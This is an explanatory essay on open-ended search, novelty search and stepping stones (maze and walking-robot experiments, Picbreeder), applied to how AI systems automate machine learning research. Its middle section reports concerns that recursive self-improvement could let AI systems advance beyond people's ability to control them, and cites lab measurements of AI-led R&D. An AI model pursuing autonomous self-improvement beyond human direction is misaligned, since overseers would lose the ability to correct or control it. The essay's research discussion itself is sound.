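# Open-ended search and stepping stones as models of machine learning discovery

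## Machine learning research described as a search

Open-endedness is the study of processes that keep producing new and worthwhile results without a built-in end. The usual example is biological evolution, which has run for billions of years without converging on a best organism. Researchers in the field also count art and science among such processes, and they have written computer programs meant to be open-ended. Their best-known claim is that a search aimed directly at an ambitious goal often misses the intermediate discoveries that lead to it.

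Machine learning is a good field for testing the claim. In machine learning, a program acquires a skill from data or practice instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and researchers search for better ways for programs to learn. AI systems now do a growing share of this research. Whether they would keep making discoveries or soon exhaust a narrow set of ideas depends on what kind of search research is.

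### Candidates, variation, evaluation, selection, memory

Any search has candidates, the things one could try. In machine learning, these are algorithms, architectures (how a network's parts connect) and training recipes (the data, schedule and settings of a training run). Variation means creating new candidates by editing or combining old ones, and evaluation means running experiments on them. Selection is the choice of which results to follow up, and memory is the papers and code that the next person starts from.

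A small change to an optimiser illustrates this. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them gradually to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are. The optimiser is the rule for each change. The simplest rule is w ← w − ηg, where w is a weight, g is the slope of the loss at that weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. This rule is the existing candidate, and a researcher edits it so that steps build up momentum: v ← βv + g, then w ← w − ηv. Setting β = 0 gives the old rule, while with β = 0.9 each step carries over nine tenths of the accumulated push from earlier steps.

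To evaluate the edit, the researcher trains the same small network under the old and new rules, for the same number of steps and from several random starting points, and compares the losses on data that neither run trained on. Selection is the decision whether to try the new rule in a large, expensive run. If it does well there, the code goes into a shared library, a paper describes it, and other people's edits begin from the new rule. One of them might add a second running average, of squared slopes, and use it to scale the steps. The widely used optimiser Adam has roughly this form. The library and the paper serve as the search's memory, which makes such a combination easy because nobody has to rediscover the first running average to add the second.

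Suppose four runs end with the following losses. The numbers are invented, and lower is better.

| | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| No momentum (β = 0) | 2.50 | 2.70 |
| Momentum (β = 0.9) | 2.60 | 2.42 |

The objective here is the loss, a fixed goal with a score for how close each candidate comes. A researcher who starts at 2.50 and changes one setting at a time finds that the score gets worse in both directions and gives up. The starting point is a local optimum, a candidate that every small change makes worse even though a better one exists further away. Momentum at the old learning rate, which scores 2.60, is a stepping stone, an intermediate discovery from which search can reach a later one that often doesn't resemble it. It scores worse than the starting point, which is a small example of what the field calls deception.

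An experienced researcher would avoid this trap by retuning the learning rate whenever the optimiser changes. That habit is part of the field's accumulated knowledge, but it only helps with interactions that somebody already knows about. A recipe with 100 settings has 4,950 pairs of settings and 161,700 triples, and no laboratory tries them all at full scale.

### Where the comparison comes from, and where it is loose

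Much of the evidence about stepping stones comes from evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidates, copy them with small random changes, test the copies, and select some of them to be copied in the next round. The ordinary version selects the highest scorers. The candidates are often neural networks that control a robot by turning its sensor readings into motor commands.

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a stepping stone with simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. A walker that holds one leg up ranks last on flat ground, where the gait wastes energy, but first on a course full of high stumps, because the raised leg clears them. A search that kept only the best walker on flat ground would have discarded that gait.

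In the same paper, Wang and colleagues criticise machine learning practice. They argue that progress has come mostly through benchmarks that the community devises by hand, and that running an algorithm longer gains nothing once it has solved one. When researchers transfer what a network learned on one task to another, a person picks both tasks, so transfer happens only where people recognise its value. An open-ended process would keep generating both problems and solutions. Wang and colleagues add that human innovation almost never follows a single line of improvement towards one objective. They cite earlier work by two of them for this claim, and their experiments with walkers do not test it.

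The analogy with evolution is loose in at least two ways. First, an evolutionary algorithm varies its candidates blindly, while a researcher chooses edits based on theory, reading and hunches about what went wrong last time. A researcher who guesses well may therefore need far fewer stepping stones than a blind search. Second, the walker gets a score at the end of every course, but according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, success in research is often neither immediately clear nor verifiable, and people have to test hypotheses, backtrack and consider unconventional approaches. The optimiser example was easy to describe because it ended with a number. A proposal for a new way to study what networks learn has no such number, so selection depends on someone's judgment.

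### The rate question and the coverage question

"Will AI run out of ideas?" is too vague to answer. It contains two questions, and evidence on one need not settle the other.

The rate question is whether useful new ideas keep coming as more research is done. Let U(n) be the number of distinct useful ideas a field has found after n experiments of equal size. If U grows in proportion to n, the millionth experiment yields as many new ideas on average as the tenth. If U grows like the logarithm of n, each doubling of the total number of experiments brings the same number of new ideas, so a field that runs experiments at a constant rate finds new ideas more and more slowly but never stops finding them. If U approaches a ceiling, the field eventually runs out of useful new ideas.

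U has no good measure. Wang and colleagues list the measurement of innovation among their field's open problems, and a count of ideas would treat a trivial tweak and a major advance alike. The shapes still differ in ways that matter, and they depend on the domain as much as on the searcher. In the first version of the walker experiments, a few hand-picked parameters for stump height, gap width and ground roughness described every course. These allowed only a limited range of obstacles, so Wang and colleagues concluded that innovation there had to peter out, however good the algorithm. Machine learning may or may not resemble that space. Each discovery in machine learning also changes which discoveries are one step away, a set that theorists call the adjacent possible. If this raises the limit on innovation as fast as the field advances, the field will not reach it.

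The coverage question is whether automated researchers try a broad sample of the ideas within reach today or only a narrow subset. An automated researcher is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets experiments with little human direction. A laboratory can run thousands of copies of one, but copies of the same model may well propose the same ideas.

A toy calculation shows how favouring a few ideas reduces the number of different ideas a search finds. Suppose 1,000 ideas are within reach and each proposal is an independent draw from them. If every idea is equally likely, 1,000 proposals turn up about 632 different ideas. If nine proposals in ten fall on the same ten ideas and the rest are spread evenly over the other 990, 1,000 proposals turn up about 105. Getting past 600 then takes nearly ten times as many draws as when every idea is equally likely.

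A laboratory that saw only its own output could easily confuse the two problems, since proposals would repeat whether the proposer was covering only a small part of the field or the field had nothing left to find. Better prompting, a different model or a person with unusual tastes might improve poor coverage, but none of them would help if the field were exhausted.

### Why the answer bears on self-improvement

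Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The company says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. According to Fortune (2026), many safety researchers fear it because it could set off an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems advance beyond people's ability to control them. Forecasts of this kind depend on the additional AI labour finding ideas that lead to better AI.

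In the logarithmic case, each doubling of the total number of experiments yields the same number of useful ideas. Suppose each idea makes research 10% faster. Each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, so it takes the same amount of time only if the speed of research has also doubled, which requires between seven and eight ideas. With ten ideas per doubling, each doubling takes about 23% less time than the last and progress accelerates, while with five it takes about 24% more and progress slows, even though every idea helped. The real figures are unknown, but a modest difference in yield determines whether progress accelerates or slows, and poor coverage lowers the yield directly.

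Anthropic describes three possible futures, as summarised by The Decoder: the trend stalls, efficiency keeps rising while people set the direction, or AI reaches full self-improvement. The company considers a stall unlikely because progress has shown no sign of flattening so far. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because research spending has been rising steeply, which can keep capabilities improving at a steady rate even as each experiment yields less.

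Human decisions or limited computing power could also slow a field that still has plenty of ideas. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that has not been sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If people's decisions take a tenth of a project's time, automating everything else makes the project at most ten times faster. The Decoder reported that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

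### How much of the search AI systems now do

The best figures come from the laboratories, which measured themselves.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90% of it. No measured area had reached AL5, where a system would find the problem as well as solve it.

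Anthropic derived the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to judge AI-generated work carries a risk. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. The definition is a more important limit for the coverage question, because an AL4 task begins with a prompt, and a person who wrote the prompt may also have supplied the idea. The 26% is a share of work, so it could rise a long way while people still originated most of the candidates.

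OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. The report also sorts agents' work into six phases, again following Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. These map fairly well onto the five parts of the search. Designing and building are variation, running and analysing are evaluation, communicating adds to memory, and deciding is selection. Agent use had grown in every phase since January, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of agents' text. A decision takes few words, so this may understate their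 influence. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

OpenAI acknowledges that code and experiments are easy to count but that their relation to research progress is uncertain. It also notes that its computing power grew over the same period, which could explain part of the rise in experiments. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at their tasks. Over half of the tasks it judged successful in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

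OpenAI's follow-up on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, counted tasks that agents finished on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. Staff may have changed which tasks they handed over as the models improved. Agents still struggled with research judgment and planning experiments, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

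The November material's only evidence on where ideas come from is staff testimony. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reported that OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind the company's recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff who worked on safety and on post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, credited people with all of the main ideas. Among staff who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage, some described solutions they had developed with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another pre-training specialist believed they were still the better judge of which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

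## Novelty search and misleading objectives

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses a Chinese finger trap to explain deception. The trap is a woven tube that grips a finger at each end and tightens when the wearer pulls them apart. To get free, the wearer first has to push the fingers together, which looks like getting more stuck. A search that scored every attempt by how far apart the fingers had moved would discard this push, even though it is the stepping stone to the solution.

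Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score doesn't reach the objective in a reasonable amount of time. Following the score therefore fails on deceptive problems by definition. The substantive claims are that ambitious problems tend to be deceptive and that some other signal would guide the search better. Lehman and Stanley offer the first claim as a rule of thumb, and researchers had long disagreed about it. Some thought the field overemphasized deception, while Whitley concluded in 1991 that only problems with some deception are challenging. Lehman and Stanley's experiments are mostly relevant to the second claim.

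Evolutionary algorithms already had defences against misleading objectives. One makes similar candidates compete mainly with each other, which keeps the population varied, but the score still decides which of them win. Another leads the population through a series of increasingly difficult tasks, which works only if somebody already knows the stepping stones. Lehman and Stanley proposed dropping the score altogether.

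### How novelty search works

*Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* introduced novelty search in 2008. The method modifies an ordinary evolutionary algorithm so that it selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, rather than for fitness, which is their score on the objective.

Before running novelty search, the researcher has to choose a behaviour description, the features used to judge whether two candidates behave differently. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the two coordinates of the robot's position when its time ran out. Many different neural networks drive the robot to the same spot, and under this description they all count as one behaviour. Novelty search therefore doesn't amount to trying every network, because a maze has a limited number of distinguishable end positions even though the number of possible networks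 is unlimited.

The novelty score measures how sparsely earlier candidates have filled the region around the new one. It is the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the candidate, μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour among the current population and the archive, and dist is the distance between two behaviours. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15.

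In an example with invented coordinates, k is 3, the goal is at (8, 10), and distance is measured in a straight line. Four earlier robots ended at (0, 0), (8, 6), (8, 8) and (9, 7), the last three in a dead end close to the goal. Two new robots then finish their runs, and each is compared with those four.

| Robot | Ends at | Distance to goal | Distances to three nearest earlier endings | Novelty ρ |
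|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 7) | 3.00 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| B | (4, 3) | 8.06 | 5, 5, 6.40 | 5.47 |

Selection by fitness favours A, which ended in the same dead end as many others, while selection by novelty favours B, so that the next round contains more mutated copies of B's network.

A candidate enters the archive permanently if its novelty exceeds a threshold. In the 2008 version, the threshold started at 3.0. It fell by 5% if 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry, and rose by 20% if more than four candidates entered in that time. Each candidate also had a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its score. At a threshold of 3.0, B enters and A does not. A second robot that stops exactly where B did scores (0 + 5 + 5)/3 = 3.33 and also enters, but a third scores (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67 and does not. Novelty scores therefore fall as a behavior is repeated, and selection shifts to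 behaviors that are still rare.

The archive stops the population from returning to behaviours it has already left and being rewarded for them again. *BR-NS* (2021), which proposes a version of novelty search without an archive, describes how novelty search can cycle through the same behaviours. It also cites an earlier comparison in which measuring novelty against an archive was more reliable and led to more even coverage.

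The program still checks whether each candidate has reached the goal, but it uses the result only to stop the run, not to select candidates.

### The maze experiments

The simulated robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that registered the direction of the goal. Its neural network controlled how it turned and moved. The robot had 400 time steps, and a run succeeded when a robot ended within five units of the goal.

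Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of selecting networks. The first used fitness, defined as a constant minus the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the goal. The second used novelty, and the third gave every network a random score. All three used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. Every run had the same settings, with a population of 250 and up to 250,000 evaluations.

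Both mazes had dead ends that led close to the goal. In the medium maze, a robot could improve on the dead ends by getting part of the way along a winding route. In the hard maze, the search had to pass through regions of much lower fitness first.

| Selection by | Medium maze, runs solved | Medium maze, mean evaluations | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
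| Fitness | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Random score | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, selecting for fitness worked no better than selecting on random scores, while novelty search took 35,109 evaluations on average in the runs where it succeeded. The random runs rule out the explanation that any search without an objective would have done as well as novelty search. Novelty search also found smaller solutions in the medium maze, where its networks averaged about 25 connections, compared with 67 for fitness-based search.

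NEAT already has a mechanism for keeping its population varied, so a lack of variety in the ordinary sense doesn't explain the failures. Lehman and Stanley blame the objective, but their result concerns only one way of scoring it. Straight-line distance ignores the walls, and a score based on the remaining distance along the corridors would not have rewarded the dead ends. But computing that score requires knowing the route, and they argue more broadly that for ambitious objectives the stepping stones may be impossible to work out in advance. A maze can illustrate this, but it isn't evidence of how often real problems resemble the hard maze.

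Later experiments also found that novelty search outperformed fitness-based search. Lehman and Stanley report that Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 with an algorithm that started from random networks and lacked NEAT's protection of variety. Selecting for novelty alone was fastest, and combining novelty with fitness found more exact solutions. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) repeated the comparison on three maps. On the medium map, both methods succeeded in 50 runs, but fitness-based search took nearly twice as many generations. On the other two maps, fitness-based search never reached the goal, while novelty search reached it in 23 and 14 runs. If every map had the same number of runs, novelty search failed more often than it succeeded on both of these maps, a much weaker record than 39 out of 40. Sugar Search, another method that ignores the objective,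 did better than novelty search on both.

### Learning to walk

The second experiment used a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Its network had only two inputs, which indicated whether each foot was touching the ground, and controlled six joint movements. Lehman and Stanley left out the usual aids, such as forcing the gait to be symmetrical.

Almost every early network makes the robot fall over. Scoring by distance favours the robot that falls furthest, which is a poor starting point for walking. A network that swings the legs back and forth may well fall sooner and score worse, although walking needs that swing. Novelty search rewards new kinds of falls. Once the search has used up the easy ways of falling, a robot can only do something new by staying up longer.

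Fitness was the squared distance from the start. The behaviour description recorded the robot's position once a second, so two gaits could count as different even if they ended in the same place. Over 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for those from fitness-based search. The best single gait from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 metres for the best from fitness-based search. About 80% of the novelty runs produced a gait with a regular back-and-forth rhythm, while more than 40% of the fitness runs settled on a gait of fewer than four steps.

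In this task, novelty and the objective overlap more than in the maze. Robots soon reach most of the places near the start, so most unvisited places are further out, and fitness measures distance from the start. The experiment therefore shows that selecting for novelty can produce robots that travel further than selecting for distance does, but it is weaker evidence that a search can ignore the objective in general.

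### When new behaviour costs nothing

Lehman and Stanley also looked for conditions where novelty search would fail. They removed two walls from the hard maze, so that a robot could leave and travel across the empty space outside. In 100 runs each, novelty search solved this maze five times and fitness-based search twice, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In the closed maze, a robot that bumps into walls stops where many others have stopped. To stop somewhere new, it has to get around obstacles, so a high novelty score is evidence that the network has learned something about steering. Outside the maze, a robot can stop somewhere new by leaving at a slightly different angle. Its novelty score is just as high, but the score is no longer evidence that the network can steer, and the selected networks are no better than the rejected ones as starting points for reaching the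 goal.

The walking robot also had an open floor, but each extra metre required balance and coordination. The success of novelty search therefore seems to depend on how hard it is to produce new behaviour, and outer walls are only one way to make it harder. Lehman and Stanley expected similar trouble in pattern classification, the task of sorting inputs into categories, because it has no physics or walls to limit what a network can do. Machine learning research seems vulnerable to the same problem, since anyone can train a network with an untried combination of settings and learn nothing from it.

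One remedy is to require a minimum standard. In minimal criteria novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2010, a candidate that fails the standard gets a novelty score of zero. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) raised the standard as the search progressed, to keep exploration in regions of relatively high fitness. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) had a person help guide the search by picking promising candidates, as users of the picture-breeding website Picbreeder do, because novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains". MAP-Elites, a later method, keeps the best candidate of each kind. All of these methods bring back some judgment of quality.

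Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than search for an objective. Once novelty search has found a solution, nothing pushes it to improve that solution, so they suggest using an objective to fine-tune it.

### Whether the behaviour description gives away the goal

Lehman and Stanley described behaviour by position in a task about reaching a position. A sceptic could say this built much of the solution into the search, because a search that spreads its end positions throughout a maze will eventually place one at the goal.

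In Lehman and Stanley's 2008 experiment, novelty and fitness both depended only on the robot's final position. The two methods therefore used the same information about each run, and the gap between their results must come from how they used it. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show that novelty search would work if the person choosing how to describe behavior had no idea which features mattered.

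In the 2011 paper, Lehman and Stanley also tested a much less convenient description of behaviour, 400 numbers recording the robot's position at up to 200 moments. Every new route through the maze then counts as new behaviour, even if it ends at a familiar spot. The search still solved the hard maze consistently, with no significant loss of performance, even though it had many more pointless detours to explore. They attribute this to NEAT starting with small networks, which can only produce fairly simple, regular movements, so chaotic detours appear late in the search.

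Lehman and Stanley also made the description cruder by laying a grid over the maze and treating all final positions in the same square as identical. Across 24 grid sizes and 960 runs, only four runs failed to solve the hard maze within 500,000 evaluations. The search was slowest with a 16-square grid, taking about 117,000 evaluations on average. Which behaviours the description merged mattered more than how many it merged. When they used fitness as the description, all robots at the same distance from the goal counted as identical, even those on opposite sides of the maze. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs, though this still beat ordinary selection by fitness.

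The 400-number test only partly answers the sceptic. It shows that the method can cope with a long description, but it provides little evidence about descriptions full of irrelevant features, because all the numbers are positions and the last pair is the final position.

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, directly tested the effect of irrelevant features in the behaviour description. Their task was to move a point from one corner of a 100-by-100 grid to the opposite corner by random mutations. When the description included three irrelevant points, 29 of 70 runs failed to solve the task within two million evaluations. With two irrelevant points, 21 runs failed, and with none, novelty search took about 63,000 evaluations on average. They used a simpler algorithm than NEAT, so the damage might be smaller in Lehman and Stanley's setting.

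Kistemaker and Whiteson proposed another explanation for the 400-number result. In the hard maze, a robot's positions at different moments are highly correlated, so recording more of them adds little information. In the medium maze, where the correlation is lower, describing a robot by its final position alone worked better than using eight positions along its path. This fits their explanation, but the results from a third maze do not. In a star-shaped maze with many narrow corridors, using eight positions worked much better, although the correlation was only slightly higher than in the medium maze. They suspected that many robots were taking quite different paths but getting stuck in the corridors at nearly the same spot, though they did not resolve the question.

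In their view, a good behaviour description treats two candidates as the same if their mutated descendants have similar chances of reaching each level of fitness. The empty grid is symmetrical about the diagonal from start to goal, so a point and its mirror image have equal prospects. Treating them as one behaviour cut the average to about 27,000 evaluations. Folding the grid along the other diagonal shrinks the space by as much but makes the start and the goal count as the same place, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded.

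Kistemaker and Whiteson observe that the designer of a behaviour description must know which features affect success, but not how they affect it. The designer of a good fitness function must know both. Novelty search therefore does use knowledge of the task, as the sceptic says, but less than searching with a fitness function does, as Lehman and Stanley say. The difference may be small in practice, since Kistemaker and Whiteson think finding a good description could be as hard as solving the original problem.

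Later papers also examine how novelty search depends on the choice of behaviour features. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) replaced hand-picked features with systematically derived ones. All its versions of novelty search covered the range of behaviours more evenly than fitness-based search, which stayed in a narrow region and converged too early. But *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) reports that the behaviour space is still usually designed by hand, using prior knowledge of the system and the task. *Agent Spaces* (2021) concludes that the diversity achieved by novelty search depends on the beliefs of the person who sets it up.

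### What novelty search does in the long run

According to *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective*, novelty search eventually behaves like uniform random sampling of behaviours. This is useful because an algorithm can only create networks, not behaviours directly, and many random networks may produce the same few behaviours, such as driving into the nearest wall. Novelty search spreads the sample over behaviours that nobody knows how to produce directly.

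The theory also roughly predicts when this should be enough. A circle of radius five units around the goal covers about 79 square units. If, for illustration, robots could end anywhere in an area of 40,000 square units, uniform sampling would hit the circle about once in 500 tries. If the area were a hundred times larger, it would take about 50,000 tries. Real runs take longer because the early population is far from evenly spread. On this view, novelty search works when useful behaviours make up a reasonable share of those within reach, and opening the maze made that share much smaller.

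Besides spreading candidates uniformly, novelty search affects which kinds of candidates survive. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) shows that it favours individuals whose offspring behave in widely varying ways, because such offspring are more likely to reach unexplored behaviours. This is true even when the range of possible behaviours is bounded. The search therefore builds up a capacity for further change without selecting for it directly. *AI-GAs* (2019) cites a related finding that networks evolved for novelty learn general navigation skills that transfer to new environments.

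Rewarding surprise can also guide search without an objective. In *surprise search beyond objectives and novelty*, rewarding surprising behaviour solved a robot navigation task faster and more reliably on average than novelty search did, and both outperformed search for the objective. This is stronger evidence that objectives can mislead search than it is for novelty in particular.

*AI-GAs* says that rewarding novelty alone is unlikely to reproduce the growth of complexity in life on Earth. Lehman and Stanley had noticed a version of this problem in their maze experiment. After a robot reaches the goal, the search can keep producing networks indefinitely that make robots stop at slightly different coordinates. The formula counts each stopping point as a new behaviour, and some may require quite complex networks, but a person watching would just see robots stopping in one spot after another.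 Lehman and Stanley left the question of what would make such novelty interesting to future research.

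## The claim that breakthroughs cannot be planned

In 2015 Stanley and Lehman published *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a book for general readers that applied the lesson of the maze experiments to science, invention, business and careers. Its boldest claim is that the greatest achievements become less likely once somebody makes them an objective. FoAM's reading notes of the same title quote the book at length.

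### The argument

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Achievement is a search through everything that could exist, and very little of that is worth having.
2. An ambitious goal is more than one stepping stone away from what people can do now.
3. The stepping stones to such a goal usually don't resemble it, so people who think only about the goal won't recognise them.
4. Measuring progress by closeness to the goal favours things that resemble it, and so passes over the stepping stones.
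5. A search that collects new and interesting things for their own sake keeps many of these stepping stones, because it doesn't ask where they lead.

Conclusion: the best way to achieve something great is to have no particular objective.

Stanley and Lehman support the third premise with historical examples. The first computers used vacuum tubes, which nobody had developed with computers in mind. Engines existed before anyone put one in an aeroplane. The microwave oven goes back to 1946, when Percy Spencer noticed that a magnetron, a component of radar sets, had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. Stanley and Lehman propose from such cases that people almost never invented the prerequisites of a major invention with that invention in mind. A handful of well-chosen examples can't establish how often this happens.

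The premises give a reason to expect that a search without an objective will find something great, but no reason to expect that it will find the particular thing somebody wanted, such as a treatment for a given disease. Stanley and Lehman more or less accept this, since they say that greatness is possible for people who stop demanding what it should be. Finding something great may be enough for a research field that only has to keep producing valuable results, but it is little help to a patient who needs a particular treatment.

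In the book, Stanley and Lehman exempt modest goals from this claim. They think it makes good sense to set an objective and work towards it if it is only one stepping stone away. Retuning the learning rate of an optimiser that already works would presumably be such a goal.

For anything more ambitious, they recommend following what is interesting. They consider an idea interesting if it opens up new possibilities, and they treat novelty as a rough sign of this because anything new might lead to something newer still. They also think lucky discoveries usually depend on an open-minded person with a strong gut feeling about which plan will give the most interesting results. A researcher who takes this view still makes plans, but judges results by what they make possible instead of how close they are to a distant goal.

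### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures, is Stanley and Lehman's model of a search that collects stepping stones. As Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) describe in *Picbreeder*, a user saw 15 images, picked one or more, and got 15 mutated offspring. The user could repeat this as often as they liked and then publish the result. Anyone else could then branch from the published image, which means they continued breeding from it.

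Branching mattered because users tire during long sessions. The average session that produced a published image lasted about 20 generations, but the average published image had about 151 generations behind it, over a chain of roughly ten earlier sessions. By August 2010, three years after the site opened, users had published more than 7,500 images, 88% of them branched from another image.

A small neural network draws each picture. It takes a point's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour or a shade of grey. Its nodes apply simple functions such as the sine, which repeats, and the bell-shaped Gaussian, which gives the same value for x and −x. If the rest of the network receives x only through a Gaussian, the left and right halves of the picture match. NEAT, the algorithm from the maze experiments, evolves the networks.

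Secretan and colleagues also let the networks evolve with random selections instead of a user's choices. The resulting pictures had some structure but didn't look like anything familiar. The recognisable faces, animals and planets on the site therefore depended on people's choices, even though the site as a whole had no target.

In his slides *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley describes how he found a picture of a car. He started from an alien face that another user had evolved, hoping to get more alien faces, but as he bred it, the eyes moved down and turned into wheels. He argues that he would never have picked the alien if he had wanted a car, since it doesn't look like one. He also argues that each person benefits when others do not follow the path that person thinks is right, because they may lay the stepping stones that person will need.

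But Stanley started with the aim of breeding alien faces, and dropped it when something better turned up. Secretan and colleagues mention that some users may try to evolve a particular thing, such as an insect. Picbreeder was therefore a search with no shared objective, in which individuals could pursue small objectives and abandon them. It is weaker evidence for searching with no objectives at all.

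The site's ratings give some idea of how well people could spot stepping stones by their appeal. Top-rated images had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, compared with 0.09 for all images, so a high rating was a useful sign. But only about 280 of the 763 top-rated images had a top-rated parent. If the site had let people branch only from top-rated images, it would have lost many of the rest.

### Turning the discoveries into targets

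Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether Picbreeder's algorithm could find its own discoveries again when it was told to look for them. They chose six published images, though not the car, and replaced the human user with a score for resemblance to the target. The score compares the candidate and the target on every pixel's shade and on the change in shade between neighbouring pixels. With c for the candidate's value on one of these features and t for the target's, the formulas are:

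error on one feature = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

fitness = 1 − (mean error over all features)²

A perfect copy scored 1, and a run counted as a success if it scored above 0.75. Each target had 20 runs, each lasting up to 30,000 generations, with a population of 150 instead of Picbreeder's 15.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that succeeded | Mean generations when successful | Connections in original | Mean connections in copies |
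|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – | 57 | – |

Of the 120 runs, 26 succeeded, or about 22%. A failed run could test up to 4.5 million images, while the users whose choices led to the skull went through 74 generations of 15 images, about 1,100 in all.

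Woolley and Stanley blame the objective for both the failures and the larger networks. A score for resemblance rewards small local improvements, so the search keeps adding structure to fix one part of the picture at a time. In the skull runs that they illustrate, however, the final networks had between 22 and 29 connections, far fewer than the original's 57, so these runs seem to have stalled before they built enough structure to draw a skull.

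They anticipated two objections. The first is that NEAT is a poor algorithm for the job, but NEAT had already produced all six images. The second is that their score measured resemblance badly. They replied that a better measure would have made matters worse. The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so a more accurate score would have penalised those ancestors more severely.

They did check that the score could guide a search at all. When they supplied the right network structure for the Simple image and let evolution adjust only the connection weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, after 353 generations on average. But this was the easiest target, and they never tried another score on the hard ones. Their claim that no image comparison could reward the right stepping stones therefore rests on the pictures' ancestry, and a later experiment gives some reason to doubt it.

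### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), including Stanley and Lehman, tried a different search method on the skull. They rearranged the evolved network into the regular layers that modern training methods use, without changing what it computed. They then gave a network of the same shape random weights and used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to train it to copy the skull. SGD, the standard way of training neural networks, adjusts all the weights together at each step.

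After 100,000 steps the copy looked identical to the original. SGD also reproduced a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder. The 2011 failures therefore can't be due to the objective alone, because Kumar and colleagues' error score also measured resemblance pixel by pixel, and SGD reproduced the skull using it. Whether an objective is deceptive depends partly on which steps the search method can take. The network's structure matters too, since SGD got stuck in all three attempts on the evolved network's original, irregular wiring.

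Kumar and colleagues focused more on what had happened inside the networks. In the Picbreeder skull, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones, and separate nodes correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. They call this a unified factored representation, meaning that the network stores each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. In the SGD copy, the two halves don't become symmetric until the final layer. They call this a fractured entangled representation, fractured because the network builds the same thing separately in several places, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another.

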